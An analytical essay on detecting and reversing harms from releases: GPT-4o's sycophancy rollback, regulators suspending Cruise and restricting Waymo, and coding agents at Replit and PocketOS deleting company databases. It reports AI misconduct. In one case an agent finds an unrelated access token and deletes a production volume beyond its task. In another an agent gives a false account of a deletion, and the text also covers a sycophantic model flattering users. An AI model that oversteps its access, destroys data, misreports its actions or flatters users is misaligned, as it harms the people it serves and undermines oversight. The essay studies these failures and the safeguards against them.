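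The A/B test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. People often enjoy flattery, so these measures could record the harm as an improvement. A larger trial would only have shown more precisely that users liked the model. In the detection formula, p has to be the chance that the harm both occurs and registers as harm in the company's measurements. For sycophancy, the chance that it would register as harm was close to zero.

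The training may have gone wrong for the same reason. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone but had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI had said earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it focused too much on short-term feedback and didn't fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A brief trial would tend to repeat that mistake because it also relies on short-term feedback.

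The expert testers were the only people in the process who came close to identifying the problem, and no rule let their doubts stop the release. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over problems of behaviour or personality, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B results look good. It also said it was adding tests for sycophancy, the harm it missed in April 2025. The commitment to block launches might also catch harms that nobody has thought to measure yet.

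By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, a set of standing instructions to the model, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began returning to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder (2025) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on Tuesday that the rollback was complete for free users and would reach paying users later that day. The revocation delay was therefore about five days from the start of the release, most of it spent on detection.

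The programmer Simon Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's longer account to a good postmortem of an outage, except that the incident was "an AI personality bug". OpenAI's recovery was technically much easier than CrowdStrike's. GPT-4o runs on OpenAI's servers, so the company could restore the earlier model for everyone without anyone having to touch a user's computer.

But rolling back GPT-4o didn't change the conversations people had already had. A man whom the model encouraged on Saturday to quit his job might have resigned by Tuesday, and restoring the earlier model wouldn't get him his job back. If one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users at the time acted on bad encouragement, that would be 5,000 people. CrowdStrike could track its recovery by counting the sensors still offline, but it's hard to see how anyone could count the people who took a sycophantic model's advice.

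### Who goes first

A staged release, when it works, exposes the first group to faults that everyone else then avoids. If a fault affects one machine in 2,000, about five users in a first group of 10,000 will be affected, and stopping the release at that point will spare more than 4,000 others. Those five will still need a repair or compensation, so somebody has to decide who should be in the first group.

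The fairest way to stage a release may be to give it to volunteers first. The Record's *CrowdStrike tells Congress of two process changes to address July outage incident* (2024) describes CrowdStrike's early adopters as "essentially serving as guinea pigs", but they choose this role and get the newest protection in return. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI said it planned to add an opt-in "alpha" phase to some of its tests, for users who want to give feedback before a launch.

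Volunteers may not resemble other users. People who sign up to test a chatbot are probably more interested in AI than most, and perhaps less likely to use it alone at night in a crisis. If a fault appears only on computers that run a certain hospital program, and no hospital volunteers, then p is zero in the first group no matter how common the fault is elsewhere. A random sample would be more representative, but it would include people who never agreed to take the risk, and some who could be badly hurt.

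Customers can partly protect their critical computers from a faulty update. Meyers suggested that they enrol test systems as early adopters and let their most critical systems wait. A hospital could put a spare computer with the same software in the first group and the computers in its operating theatres in the last. The spare would reveal many of the same faults, and no patient would depend on it. Chatbots have no equivalent, because testing one on a person in crisis would put that person at risk.

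Delaying an update has its own risks. Meyers warned that customers who delay go without the latest information about threats, and he said CrowdStrike can't override their choice, even in an emergency. Customers who wait also depend on others to go first. If every hospital waited for the others, the first one to install the update would be the test group, whether or not it had agreed to that. And when a hospital does volunteer a computer that it needs, its patients share the risk without having had a say.

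## Driverless-car permits in California: Cruise in 2023 and Waymo in 2026

Like those patients, people who share a road with a driverless car are not asked before a trial begins. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides when a company may widen its trials, and it can withdraw a permit if the cars prove unsafe. In October 2023, it suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, 22 days after a Cruise car dragged an injured woman along a street. In November 2026, it barred Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, from the state's freeways after Waymo's cars had repeatedly driven into roadworks there, though nobody had reported an injury.

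### The permit sequence

A company starts by testing with a safety driver at the wheel who can take over. It then applies to test with nobody at the wheel, and finally to deploy its cars commercially. The DMV can limit a permit to certain places. Until 21 November 2025, Waymo's permitted area in Northern California covered only the San Francisco Peninsula and San Jose, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. To charge fares, a company also needs approval from the California Public Utilities Commission, whose rules build on the DMV's permits, as CPUC (2026) explains in a letter approving a Waymo application.

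Few companies get past the first permit stage. According to a California State Assembly paper, 36 companies have a permit to test with a driver, and six have received one to test without a driver.

Because each stage has its own permit, the DMV can return a company to an earlier stage instead of banning its cars from the road. It did this to Cruise, which lost its permits for deployment and driverless testing but could still test with a safety driver.

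### The Cruise crash and the 22 days that followed

At about 9.30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a vehicle hit a woman in a San Francisco crosswalk, and she fell into the path of a driverless Cruise car. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the Cruise car braked hard but ran over her before it stopped. It then began to pull over with her still underneath, and travelled about 20 feet, reaching 7 mph, before it stopped again.

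Pulling over after a collision usually makes sense because it clears the lane, but it is dangerous if the software hasn't located the injured person. After an emergency stop, a factory press stays still until someone resets it, whereas the Cruise car started moving again by itself.

A car moving at 7 mph covers 20 feet in about two seconds. Even allowing for starting and stopping, the car probably dragged the woman for only a few seconds, and no regulator can withdraw a permit that fast. No later order could undo her injuries. A suspension could only protect other people from the same manoeuvre, and the DMV took 22 days to impose one.

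The DMV didn't have the full video for the first 11 of those days. On 3 October, its officials and the California Highway Patrol met Cruise's representatives to discuss the crash. The video they saw ended when the car first stopped, and Cruise did not tell them that the car had moved again. The DMV found out from another government agency, asked for the rest of the footage and received it on 13 October. In its order, the DMV explained why it did not have the full video sooner, but not why it then took another 11 days to suspend the permits, on 24 October.

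The two delays mattered about equally. If Cruise had disclosed the drag at the meeting and the DMV had still taken 11 days to act, the suspension would have come 10 days sooner, on 14 October. If the DMV had acted on the day it received the full video, the suspension would have come 11 days sooner.

A law firm hired by Cruise concluded in January 2024 that the company's staff had tried to play the full video at the meeting, but a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing all of it. The firm, too, found that nobody from Cruise said aloud that the car had dragged the pedestrian.

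The DMV gave two grounds for suspending the deployment permit: the cars were not safe for public operation, and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise had to stop commercial service at once, and police could impound any car that kept operating under the suspended permit. The company could request a hearing, which the DMV would have to hold within 21 days, but a request would not delay the suspension. According to the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), the suspension had no set end date. Suspending a permit before a hearing is reasonable when the company stands to lose revenue but a delay could leave a pedestrian permanently injured.

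In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how their software responded after a collision. Over the next year, the utilities commission fined it $112,500 and the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), fined it $1.5 million. Cruise also agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. These penalties, which totalled about $2.1 million, were for failing to disclose information, not for dragging the woman. The company settled with her, reportedly for between $8 million and $12 million, which compensated her but couldn't restore her health. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

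### The rules of April 2026

The DMV adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, some effective immediately and others to be phased in over several months. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists the main changes. Before a company can apply for commercial deployment, it must complete 50,000 miles in each testing phase for light vehicles, or 500,000 for heavy ones. It must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument that its hardware, software and operations are safe.

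Other provisions could let regulators revoke a permit sooner. Police can now send a company a notice of noncompliance when its driverless car breaks a traffic law, and these notices may reveal a pattern of small violations before one causes an injury. The rules also expand collision reporting and require companies to report system failures and hard braking. These reports are useful only if they are complete, and Cruise's account of its crash was incomplete.

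Once officials know of an emergency, they can close an area to driverless cars electronically, a step the rules call geofencing. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave, and no more of its cars may enter. A car at 25 mph travels about eight-tenths of a mile in two minutes. A closure could therefore clear the streets around a burning building, but it would not have helped the woman under the Cruise car, who was injured within seconds.

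The DMV can also limit a company's fleet size, or where, how fast and in what weather its cars may drive. These options may make it easier to act early, because an official who can only suspend a permit or leave it alone may wait for stronger evidence than one who can keep the cars off wet roads.

### What 50,000 test miles can show

If a company's cars drive 50,000 miles without a given kind of crash, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the rate of such crashes at about one every 16,700 miles, a little more than many Americans drive in a year.

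Deaths are so rare that ruling out an unacceptable rate takes far more driving than California requires. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of the research institute RAND, estimated that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. That is about three times the average distance per death in the US, which was 92 million miles at the rate the paper used (1.09 deaths per 100 million miles). California requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles, or 1/5,500 of the paper's estimate.

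| Miles without an event | Rate still possible, at the 95% bound |
|---|---|
| 50,000 (light vehicles, one phase) | one per 16,700 miles |
| 500,000 (heavy vehicles, one phase) | one per 167,000 miles |
| 170 million | one per 57 million miles |
| 275 million (RAND's estimate) | one per 92 million miles |

The third row is there because Waymo said in May 2026 that it had collected 170 million autonomous miles, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety*. Even if no crash involving its cars had been fatal, that would be too few miles to show that they kill people less often than human drivers do.

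Regulators can't reasonably require 275 million miles from a company that is only allowed to run test cars. The 50,000-mile requirement screens for common faults, and the DMV has to rely on the safety case and later monitoring for rarer ones.

A company could also complete 50,000 miles on city streets without encountering a closed freeway lane. Its software may change after the test, as Waymo's did several times in 2026.

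### Waymo's incursions into freeway roadworks

Waymo began freeway service in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which gives Waymo's own account, describes 13 incursions into construction zones the following spring. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its operations identified closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Their software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

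In one of the May incidents, a Waymo taking Elliot Slade and his fiancée home to San Francisco sped through a construction zone with police in pursuit. Slade thought they were going to die. Waymo compensated him with three free rides worth up to $40 each, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, but he wasn't sure he would use them.

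Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, a day after the seven incursions, and in June it recalled 3,871 vehicles. The recall was a software update that required no garage visits. Waymo owns all the cars and updates their software itself, so it avoided CrowdStrike's problem of machines that could not download a fix. The update improved recognition of freeway construction zones, gave them higher priority, and made cars slow down when they might be in one.

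According to the recall report, the first cars returned to freeways on 25 June and all of them had the update by 29 June. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) dates the resumption to late July, perhaps because Waymo restored the service gradually.

The update did not solve the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 5 November, three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, on Interstate 280, a Waymo began to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back the traffic behind them in a traffic break. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

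Waymo responded on 6 November by narrowing the conditions in which its cars could use freeways. Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes that workers had coned off, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026). Stopping all driverless freeway driving on 6 November would have prevented those incursions. Waymo instead tried to restrict only the risky part of freeway driving, which requires knowing in advance where closures will be, when the original fault was a failure to recognise closures.

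Remote staff can't reliably make up for that failure at freeway speed. Waymo's cars can ask a human operator for help when the software can't interpret a scene. But a car at 70 mph covers about 100 feet every second, and Andrew Hawkins, transportation editor of The Verge, points out in KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026) that even a short communication delay becomes a serious problem at that speed.

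On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo from driverless testing and service on all California freeways, calling its freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". The company may resume once it shows that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations they are meant to handle. Waymo stopped commercial freeway rides in its other markets the same day. It continued freeway tests with specialists at the wheel, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026).

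Waymo filed another recall over closed lanes on 19 November, covering 4,488 vehicles. It had applied an interim remedy to all of them by 11 November, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*. Rivers describes that remedy as keeping the cars off freeways. As of 30 November, Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy.

### A full suspension and a narrow restriction

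The DMV restricted Waymo in time to prevent an injury, but when it acted against Cruise, the woman under the car had already been injured. It restricted Waymo six days after the incursion near Burlingame, but 177 days after the very similar events of 18 May. Between May and the new restriction, it relied on earlier restrictions and corrective measures that were not enough.

Waymo says that none of the 11 closed-lane incidents in October and November caused a collision or an injury. This is weak evidence that such incidents are harmless. The rule of three is only rough for so few events, but the full formula, (1 − p)<sup>11</sup> = 0.05, gives a 95% upper bound of about 24% on the chance that an incident causes a collision. In a lane where people are working on foot, a collision could easily kill someone.

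The narrower restriction suits Waymo's fault because the closures are on freeways. Cruise's fault was harder to confine, since a car could trap a pedestrian on almost any street where it operated. The DMV also had less reason to trust Cruise's account of what its cars could do. A regulator can keep a restriction narrow only if it is fairly confident that it knows where the danger ends, and much of that knowledge comes from the company.

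Some of Waymo's problems extend beyond freeways. Its second recall of 19 November followed a collision at an intersection where a police officer was directing traffic. The car stopped at the officer's signal, but when passing vehicles hid the officer from its sensors, it drove on without permission and collided with another vehicle. Waymo had finished updating its fleet for this fault on 6 November.

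Federal investigators are also examining whether an update from late 2025 failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the update. A freeway restriction does not protect children getting off those buses.

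The DMV's authority also applies only in California. Waymo itself chose to stop its freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, and California's order would not prevent it from resuming there first. Philip Koopman, a specialist in driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, still welcomed the withdrawal from freeways, calling it "more of a firm hand than we've seen before" in WPXI's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026).

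The DMV will have to decide how much evidence is enough to lift the restriction. Two rounds of corrective measures have already failed, so it should probably ask for more than a description of the next software update. It would be better to count closures than miles, because a car can drive hundreds of miles without meeting a cone. If Waymo's cars passed 300 closures without entering one, the 95% upper bound on the incursion rate would be about one per 100 closures. Lowering it to one per 1,000 would take 3,000 closures without an incursion. Waymo could collect these encounters in the tests with specialists at the wheel, provided it counted every time a specialist had to take over as a failure.

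### The injuries that a suspension may cause

If Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers do, taking them off the road will also lead to injuries. Passengers who can't get a Waymo may drive or take an ordinary taxi, and some of those trips will end in crashes that a Waymo would have avoided. Reinstating the permit later won't undo those injuries, just as suspending Cruise didn't undo the pedestrian's.

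Potter notes that Waymo claims 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. In May 2026, the Los Angeles Times gave the company's figure as 13 times fewer injury-causing collisions, or a reduction of about 92%. The two injury figures probably refer to different kinds of injury or different periods.

All these figures come from Waymo, which has a stake in how they look. The result of the comparison can also depend on choices such as which human drivers and roads to include and how to allow for minor crashes that people never report.

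Less biased evidence is more limited but mostly supports the same conclusion. In 2024, the insurer Swiss Re studied liability claims from 25.3 million Waymo miles and found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than human drivers would generate. Insurance claims are harder for a company to define in its own favour, but Waymo employees co-wrote the study. The Los Angeles Times analysed federal data and reported in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, though this doesn't show how the rate compares with human drivers'. It also reported that accidents involving Waymos in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company put more cars on the road.

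Raw crash counts can mislead in the other direction. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026), from the truckers' trade press, reports that Waymos were in 536 of the 572 crashes involving autonomous vehicles in California in 2026, up to 19 November. But the State Assembly paper describes Waymo as the only company with a deployment permit, so Waymo probably drives most of the autonomous miles. The count also includes crashes in which another driver was at fault.

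When the DMV enlarged Waymo's permit area in 2025, Waymo said it was providing over a million rides a month in the Bay Area and Los Angeles County. Suppose the DMV suspended Waymo altogether and people made all those trips with human drivers instead. If each ride were four miles long and human drivers had four injury crashes per million miles (both figures are invented), there would be about 16 injury crashes a month.

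| Waymo's true injury-crash rate, compared with human drivers | Injury crashes a month with Waymo | Effect of a full suspension |
|---|---|---|
| 82% lower (Waymo's claim) | 2.9 | 13 more |
| 40% lower | 9.6 | 6 more |
| The same | 16 | none |
| 20% higher | 19.2 | 3 fewer |

If Waymo's claim is right, each month of a full suspension would cause about 13 injury crashes. Even if the true advantage were half as large, the harm would still be considerable. The totals would be smaller if some passengers took a train or stayed at home.

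These injuries would also be much harder to trace than the one in San Francisco. Nobody could identify which 13 crashes the suspension had caused, so no victim would have a video to show or a regulator to complain to. An official who suspends a permit is therefore unlikely to be blamed for these injuries and may give them too little weight.

However, an average over all driving is weak evidence about a specific fault. Waymo's cars could have 82% fewer injury crashes overall and still be more dangerous beside a closed lane than a human driver would be. The road workers there would bear that risk, while most of the benefit would go to other people. Suspending service may also push a company to correct a fault sooner, which would prevent injuries once the service returns. The calculation also depends on data from the company, so it would have been of little use for Cruise, which had just left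 the most important part of a crash out of its account.

The argument from safety is much stronger against a full suspension than against a freeway restriction, because the restriction leaves Waymo's street service running at over half a million trips a week nationwide. Passengers who accept a slower route can still take a Waymo, and only those who switch to a human driver lose whatever safety advantage the cars have. However, freeways generally have fewer crashes per mile than city streets because they have no crossings or oncoming traffic, so a Waymo that avoids the freeway on the way to the airport may pass many more pedestrians.

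## AI agents that deleted company data: Replit in 2025 and PocketOS in 2026

Deleted data can be fully restored from an exact copy, whereas no decision about a permit could heal the woman whom the Cruise car dragged. In July 2025, a coding agent (an AI agent that writes and runs software) made by the company Replit wiped a database belonging to a project of the software investor Jason Lemkin. On 24 April 2026, another coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, whose software runs car-rental businesses. PocketOS spent the weekend working from a three-month-old copy before its hosting company found a better one.

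### Replit's code freeze

The Replit dispute was partly about a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change a program. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the company had heard users' "pain" over this and was working on a mode that would let them plan and chat without risk to their code (Fortune, 2025). His reply implies that telling the agent about a freeze had not been enough to protect a project.

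A planning mode is safer than an instruction only if ordinary software blocks the agent's changes, whatever the model generates. Cursor, the programming tool that PocketOS used, already had a planning mode. But in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, recounts that in December 2025 a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in how the mode's restrictions were enforced.

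Lemkin also told Fortune that he shouldn't have relied on what Replit's agent told him about the deletion, and that he would have found out it was wrong if he had challenged it. A false account of a deletion can cause further harm, because a user who believes the data is gone may stop looking for a backup or overwrite what is left.

### The call that deleted PocketOS's database

PocketOS's agent ran in Cursor on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes, it encountered a login credential that didn't match. It then searched for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to the task.

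Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains. He didn't know that it also worked for every other operation on PocketOS's account at Railway, the company that hosted its data. The agent used the token to send Railway a single request to delete a volume, a virtual disk that held the production database customers were using. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

Railway received the request through its API, which lets programs send it commands, and deleted the volume at once. If a person had deleted it on Railway's website, the company would have kept the data for 48 hours in case they changed their mind. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway engineer Mahmoud Abdelwahab describes the API route as a legacy one that skipped this protection.

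Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes, and its chief executive, Jake Cooper, replied that this "1000% shouldn't be possible". Yet Railway's own documentation said that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, describes how a customer had deleted the wrong production volume with the same call eleven days earlier. A Railway employee quoted the documentation in reply. The customer gave no sign that an AI agent was involved. The API was dangerous to anyone who typed the wrong volume's name, though an agent that searches for tokens makes that mistake more likely.

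### What the agent's "confession" is worth

When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it generated several paragraphs of self-reproach, including the line "I violated every principle I was given". Crane presented this as a written confession, as did many headlines. The agent also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment.

That explanation may be correct, but the text is poor evidence for it. A language model that has just deleted a database, when prompted with a list of rules and an angry question, will tend to generate an apology that fits them. It can do this without consulting any record of why it acted, and it might have generated an equally fluent apology if the cause had been different. Replit's agent had already shown that such accounts can be wrong.

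Other evidence is much better than the agent's confession. The request shows which volume the agent deleted and which token it used, and the token's permissions show why Railway accepted the request. Crane can also check what his rules said. The one the agent quoted forbids destructive commands in Git, a tool for tracking versions of code, so read literally it didn't apply to deleting a Railway volume. Crane says his project had other safety rules, and he concludes that text in a prompt can advise a model but can't enforce anything. He is right, and his conclusion doesn't depend on the confession.

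### Whether PocketOS lost its data

The first reports said that months of data were gone. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* both took this from Crane's post of 25 April, and the Live Science article doesn't mention a recovery. Crane wrote that Railway stored a volume's backups on the volume itself, so the deletion erased them too. His newest usable backup was three months old, and more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway couldn't tell him whether it could recover anything newer.

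On Sunday, the day after that post, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. According to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, Crane and Cooper both say the recovery took 30 minutes once they were in touch. Abdelwahab writes that the customer was running again "with all their data". The two sets of reports differ because they describe different days. PocketOS was without three months of records for most of a weekend, but it did not lose them permanently.

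Abdelwahab also explains why the data had seemed lost. Railway keeps "disaster backups" at a separate site for every customer, in case of fire or hardware failure. When the agent deleted the volume, Railway's system also deleted the entries that pointed to the volume's backups, so the backups looked unavailable on screen.

It is less certain whether the recovery was complete. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) calls it "apparently" full, while PC Gamer's *Here we go again* says that Railway recovered "a more recent backup". A backup leaves out anything entered after it was made, and Abdelwahab doesn't say when this one was made. PocketOS may have lost a few hours of Friday's bookings or nothing.

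### How backups work

A snapshot records what a volume contained at one moment. It is quick to make and restore because the system can usually leave the old blocks of data in place and write only the changes elsewhere. A snapshot that depends on blocks stored on the original disk offers no protection if someone deletes that disk.

With soft deletion, the system marks data as deleted and hides it, but doesn't erase it until a deadline passes. Before the deadline, removing the mark restores all the data. Separate storage keeps a copy in another place, preferably under credentials that the main account doesn't hold. The copy survives the loss of the original disk, but it lacks any changes made since it was last updated.

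Two measures describe how good a restore is. The recovery point is the moment the restore returns the data to, and everything entered after that moment is lost. The recovery time is how long the restore takes.

Suppose a company backs up its database every night at 02:00, somebody deletes the database at 17:00, and a restore takes four hours. The company loses 15 hours of entries, including the whole working day. The service is also down until 21:00, so the records have a 19-hour gap unless staff write the evening's bookings on paper.

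| Arrangement | Entries lost | Service returns |
|---|---|---|
| Nightly backup at 02:00 | 15 hours | 21:00 |
| Backup every six hours (02:00, 08:00, 14:00) | 3 hours | 21:00 |
| Nightly backup that staff take two hours to find | 15 hours | 23:00 |
| Soft deletion, undone after ten minutes | none | 17:10 |
| Nightly backup on the deleted disk | all | not from this backup |

More frequent backups improve the recovery point but don't shorten the recovery time. PocketOS's problem resembled the one in the third row. The restore took half an hour, but roughly two days passed before it happened because nobody helping Crane knew a usable copy existed. A company can find a usable copy faster if it has practised a restore before it needs one.

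How long a company keeps its backups also matters. Railway lets customers schedule daily, weekly and monthly backups, which it keeps for 6, 27 and 89 days respectively. If a bug starts to corrupt bookings and nobody notices for ten days, every remaining daily backup will contain corrupted bookings. A weekly backup from before the bug would be clean, but restoring it would lose between 10 and 17 days of work, so a customer who can afford it should schedule both daily and weekly backups.

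### What the restore left out

On the Saturday, customers arrived to pick up cars from businesses that had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping those businesses rebuild their bookings from calendars, email confirmations and records from the payment company Stripe. He later told critics that he had been up for two days straight. Railway's copy restored the bookings, but it could not undo the weekend's disruption.

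It also couldn't reverse decisions that people had made without the records. Suppose a family had reserved the last van, but a clerk couldn't see the reservation and rented the van to someone else. When the reservation reappears on Sunday, the rental business can refund the family or apologise, but they have already missed their trip. Crane doesn't say how many customers, if any, had to leave without a car.

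The emergency repairs created work too. PocketOS had gone back to its three-month-old backup, so its newest customers had no accounts, though Stripe was still charging them. Before the recovery, Crane wrote that he expected this to take weeks to sort out. The recovery may have saved much of that effort, but it left PocketOS with two incomplete versions of its records: Railway's copy, which stopped on or before Friday, and the old backup with a weekend of corrections and new bookings. Replacing the old backup with Railway's copy would have erased whatever people had entered since the deletion, so somebody presumably had to merge the two.

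### Ways to prevent the deletion, or to survive it

A token that could only change domains would have stopped the agent at once. Crane complained that Railway's tokens couldn't be limited, but Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to a single workspace or to a single project and environment, as well as account-wide ones. PocketOS had an account-wide token, and Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's token page didn't make the choice clear.

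The two accounts are compatible. Apart from a separate system for third-party apps, the limits Abdelwahab lists restrict where a token works, not what it can do there. Managing a live website's domains requires access to its production environment, so even the narrowest of these tokens might have been able to delete the production volume.

Crane answered critics with "Didn't give it access, it found it", Information Age reports. But any program that can read a user's files can use a token stored in them, and Crane later accepted that keeping a production key on a PocketOS computer had been a mistake. Railway also offers a connection for agents that uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, and stores nothing on disk. Abdelwahab writes that an agent can't "go rogue" through it. That claim is too strong for a customer who still has an old, powerful token in another file, because an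 agent can go outside its task and find the token, as PocketOS's agent did.

Crane wants destructive operations to require approval that an agent can't complete by itself, such as typing the volume's name or approving the deletion by text message or email. But an agent can type a name too, and one with access to the mailbox could approve an email. Requiring approval would also make things harder for companies whose scripts create and delete volumes automatically, sometimes at hours when nobody may be available to approve. Abdelwahab points out that such scripts have always relied on the API to carry out their requests without asking for confirmation.

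Railway chose to delay deletions, which doesn't interrupt scripts. Since the week after the incident, it has held volumes deleted through the API for 48 hours (Railway, *Changelog #0288*, 2026). It also delays deleting their backups and emails the customer a link to cancel the deletion.

The 48-hour delay helps only if somebody notices the deletion in time. PocketOS would have noticed, because its service failed immediately. But if an agent deletes a volume of old tax records on a Friday afternoon and nobody reads the email over the weekend, the data will be gone by Monday. People can also mistake the delay for a failed command. One user saw deleted volumes still on the list and kept repeating the command, as meirelon explained in *Detached volumes can't be deleted*. The message had reported a deletion without mentioning the delay.

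**Backups the agent can't reach** saved PocketOS, and they are the only one of the four measures that helps when data is deleted but the volume holding it isn't. In May 2026, another Railway customer lost bookings and financial records to a command run inside a working database. In the thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, the customer asked for the same recovery PocketOS had received. According to the pinned answer, Railway had no such safeguard for commands run inside a database and couldn't reverse them unless the customer had made backups.

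| Measure | PocketOS's agent | Customer who chose the wrong volume | Command inside the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token for domains only | blocks the call | no help, since the customer meant to delete a volume | no help |
| Confirmation by a person | probably stops it | helps if it shows what the volume contains | no help unless the database asks too |
| 48-hour hold on volumes | full recovery | full recovery | no help |
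| Separate backup | recovery up to the last copy | recovery up to the last copy | recovery up to the last copy |

A company that could have only one of these should choose the separate backup, even though a restore may lose hours of work. A hold on deletions costs little to add and, whenever it applies, gives a better result than a restore.

### Why revoking the token would hardly have helped

The table doesn't include revoking the token because, even if Crane had revoked it everywhere one second after the deletion, his customers would have had the same problems that Saturday. A shorter lifetime might have helped more. The token was long-lived, and if it had expired after an hour, it would probably have been useless by the time the agent found it.

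PocketOS still had good reason to revoke the token. It gave access to everything in the company's account, and Abdelwahab warns that an agent that has made a mistake tends to keep going and may make things worse while trying to fix it.

Revoking an agent's token is more useful when deletion is delayed. The data still exists during the 48-hour delay, and the remaining danger is that the agent finds a way to shorten the delay or delete the backups. Revoking the token in the first few minutes would protect the copy that the company is about to restore.

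## Experiments on undoing what an AI agent has done

PocketOS got its bookings back because its hosting company had kept a copy the agent couldn't reach, but for most of a weekend nobody helping the founder knew the copy existed. It would be better to know, before an agent acts, which of its actions somebody could undo and how. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups proposed ways to work this out and tested them, mostly on simulated tools or small local files.

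In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sort agents' actions into five classes by how fully each can be undone. They then test some of the undo procedures, several of which fail.

### Five classes of action

| Class | What it takes to recover | Suggested rule for the agent | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0: no effect | nothing, because nothing outside the agent changed | act alone | read a database |
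| R1: restorable | write back a recorded earlier state that no outsider has seen change | act, then notify | save changes in Git |
| R2: compensable | a known further action, at a limited and predictable cost | ask, or stay within an approved budget | create a database table |
| R3: hard to recover | a person, an outside process or open-ended effort | ask every time | close a browser tab |
| R4: irreversible | nobody can recall the effect or compensate for it | never act alone | send a message to an outsider |

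A person can still authorise an R4 action. The classes don't account for severity, so an email wishing a customer a happy birthday is R4, while a cancelled hotel booking that ruins a holiday might be R2.

Exact restoration, the test for R1, has three requirements. Suppose the retailer's agent changes a customer's delivery address by mistake. First, somebody must have recorded the old address in full. Second, the agent or the person it works for must already be authorized to restore it without anyone else's help. Third, no outsider can have seen the new address or acted on it. If the courier has already collected the parcel, correcting the record won't bring it back. An audit log often meets only the first requirement.

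Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard under which programs called servers offer tools to agents. With AI assistance, Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools on 20 servers. They put 333 in R0, the class for tools that change nothing, and labelled 115 of the other 203 (57%) irreversible.

The 57% figure includes each tool once, however often agents use it, and the basic label reflects the broadest thing the tool can do, so the figure doesn't measure the share of agents' changes that are irreversible. A tool that accepts any database command is R4 even if a particular command changes only one row and somebody has a copy. Further rules can lower the class for narrowly defined uses, and any call the system doesn't recognise counts as R4.

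The labels are also drafts, and the evidence that they are right is weak. Sufi reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148. The ratings matched the draft label for 75 tools, were higher for 67 and were lower for six. For 139 of these ratings, Sufi approved an AI's suggestions in batches, so the review was neither independent of the project nor entirely human. Disagreement was greatest over the label "restorable", which matters most for letting agents act alone. The review kept only one of the 31 tools with that draft label in the class.

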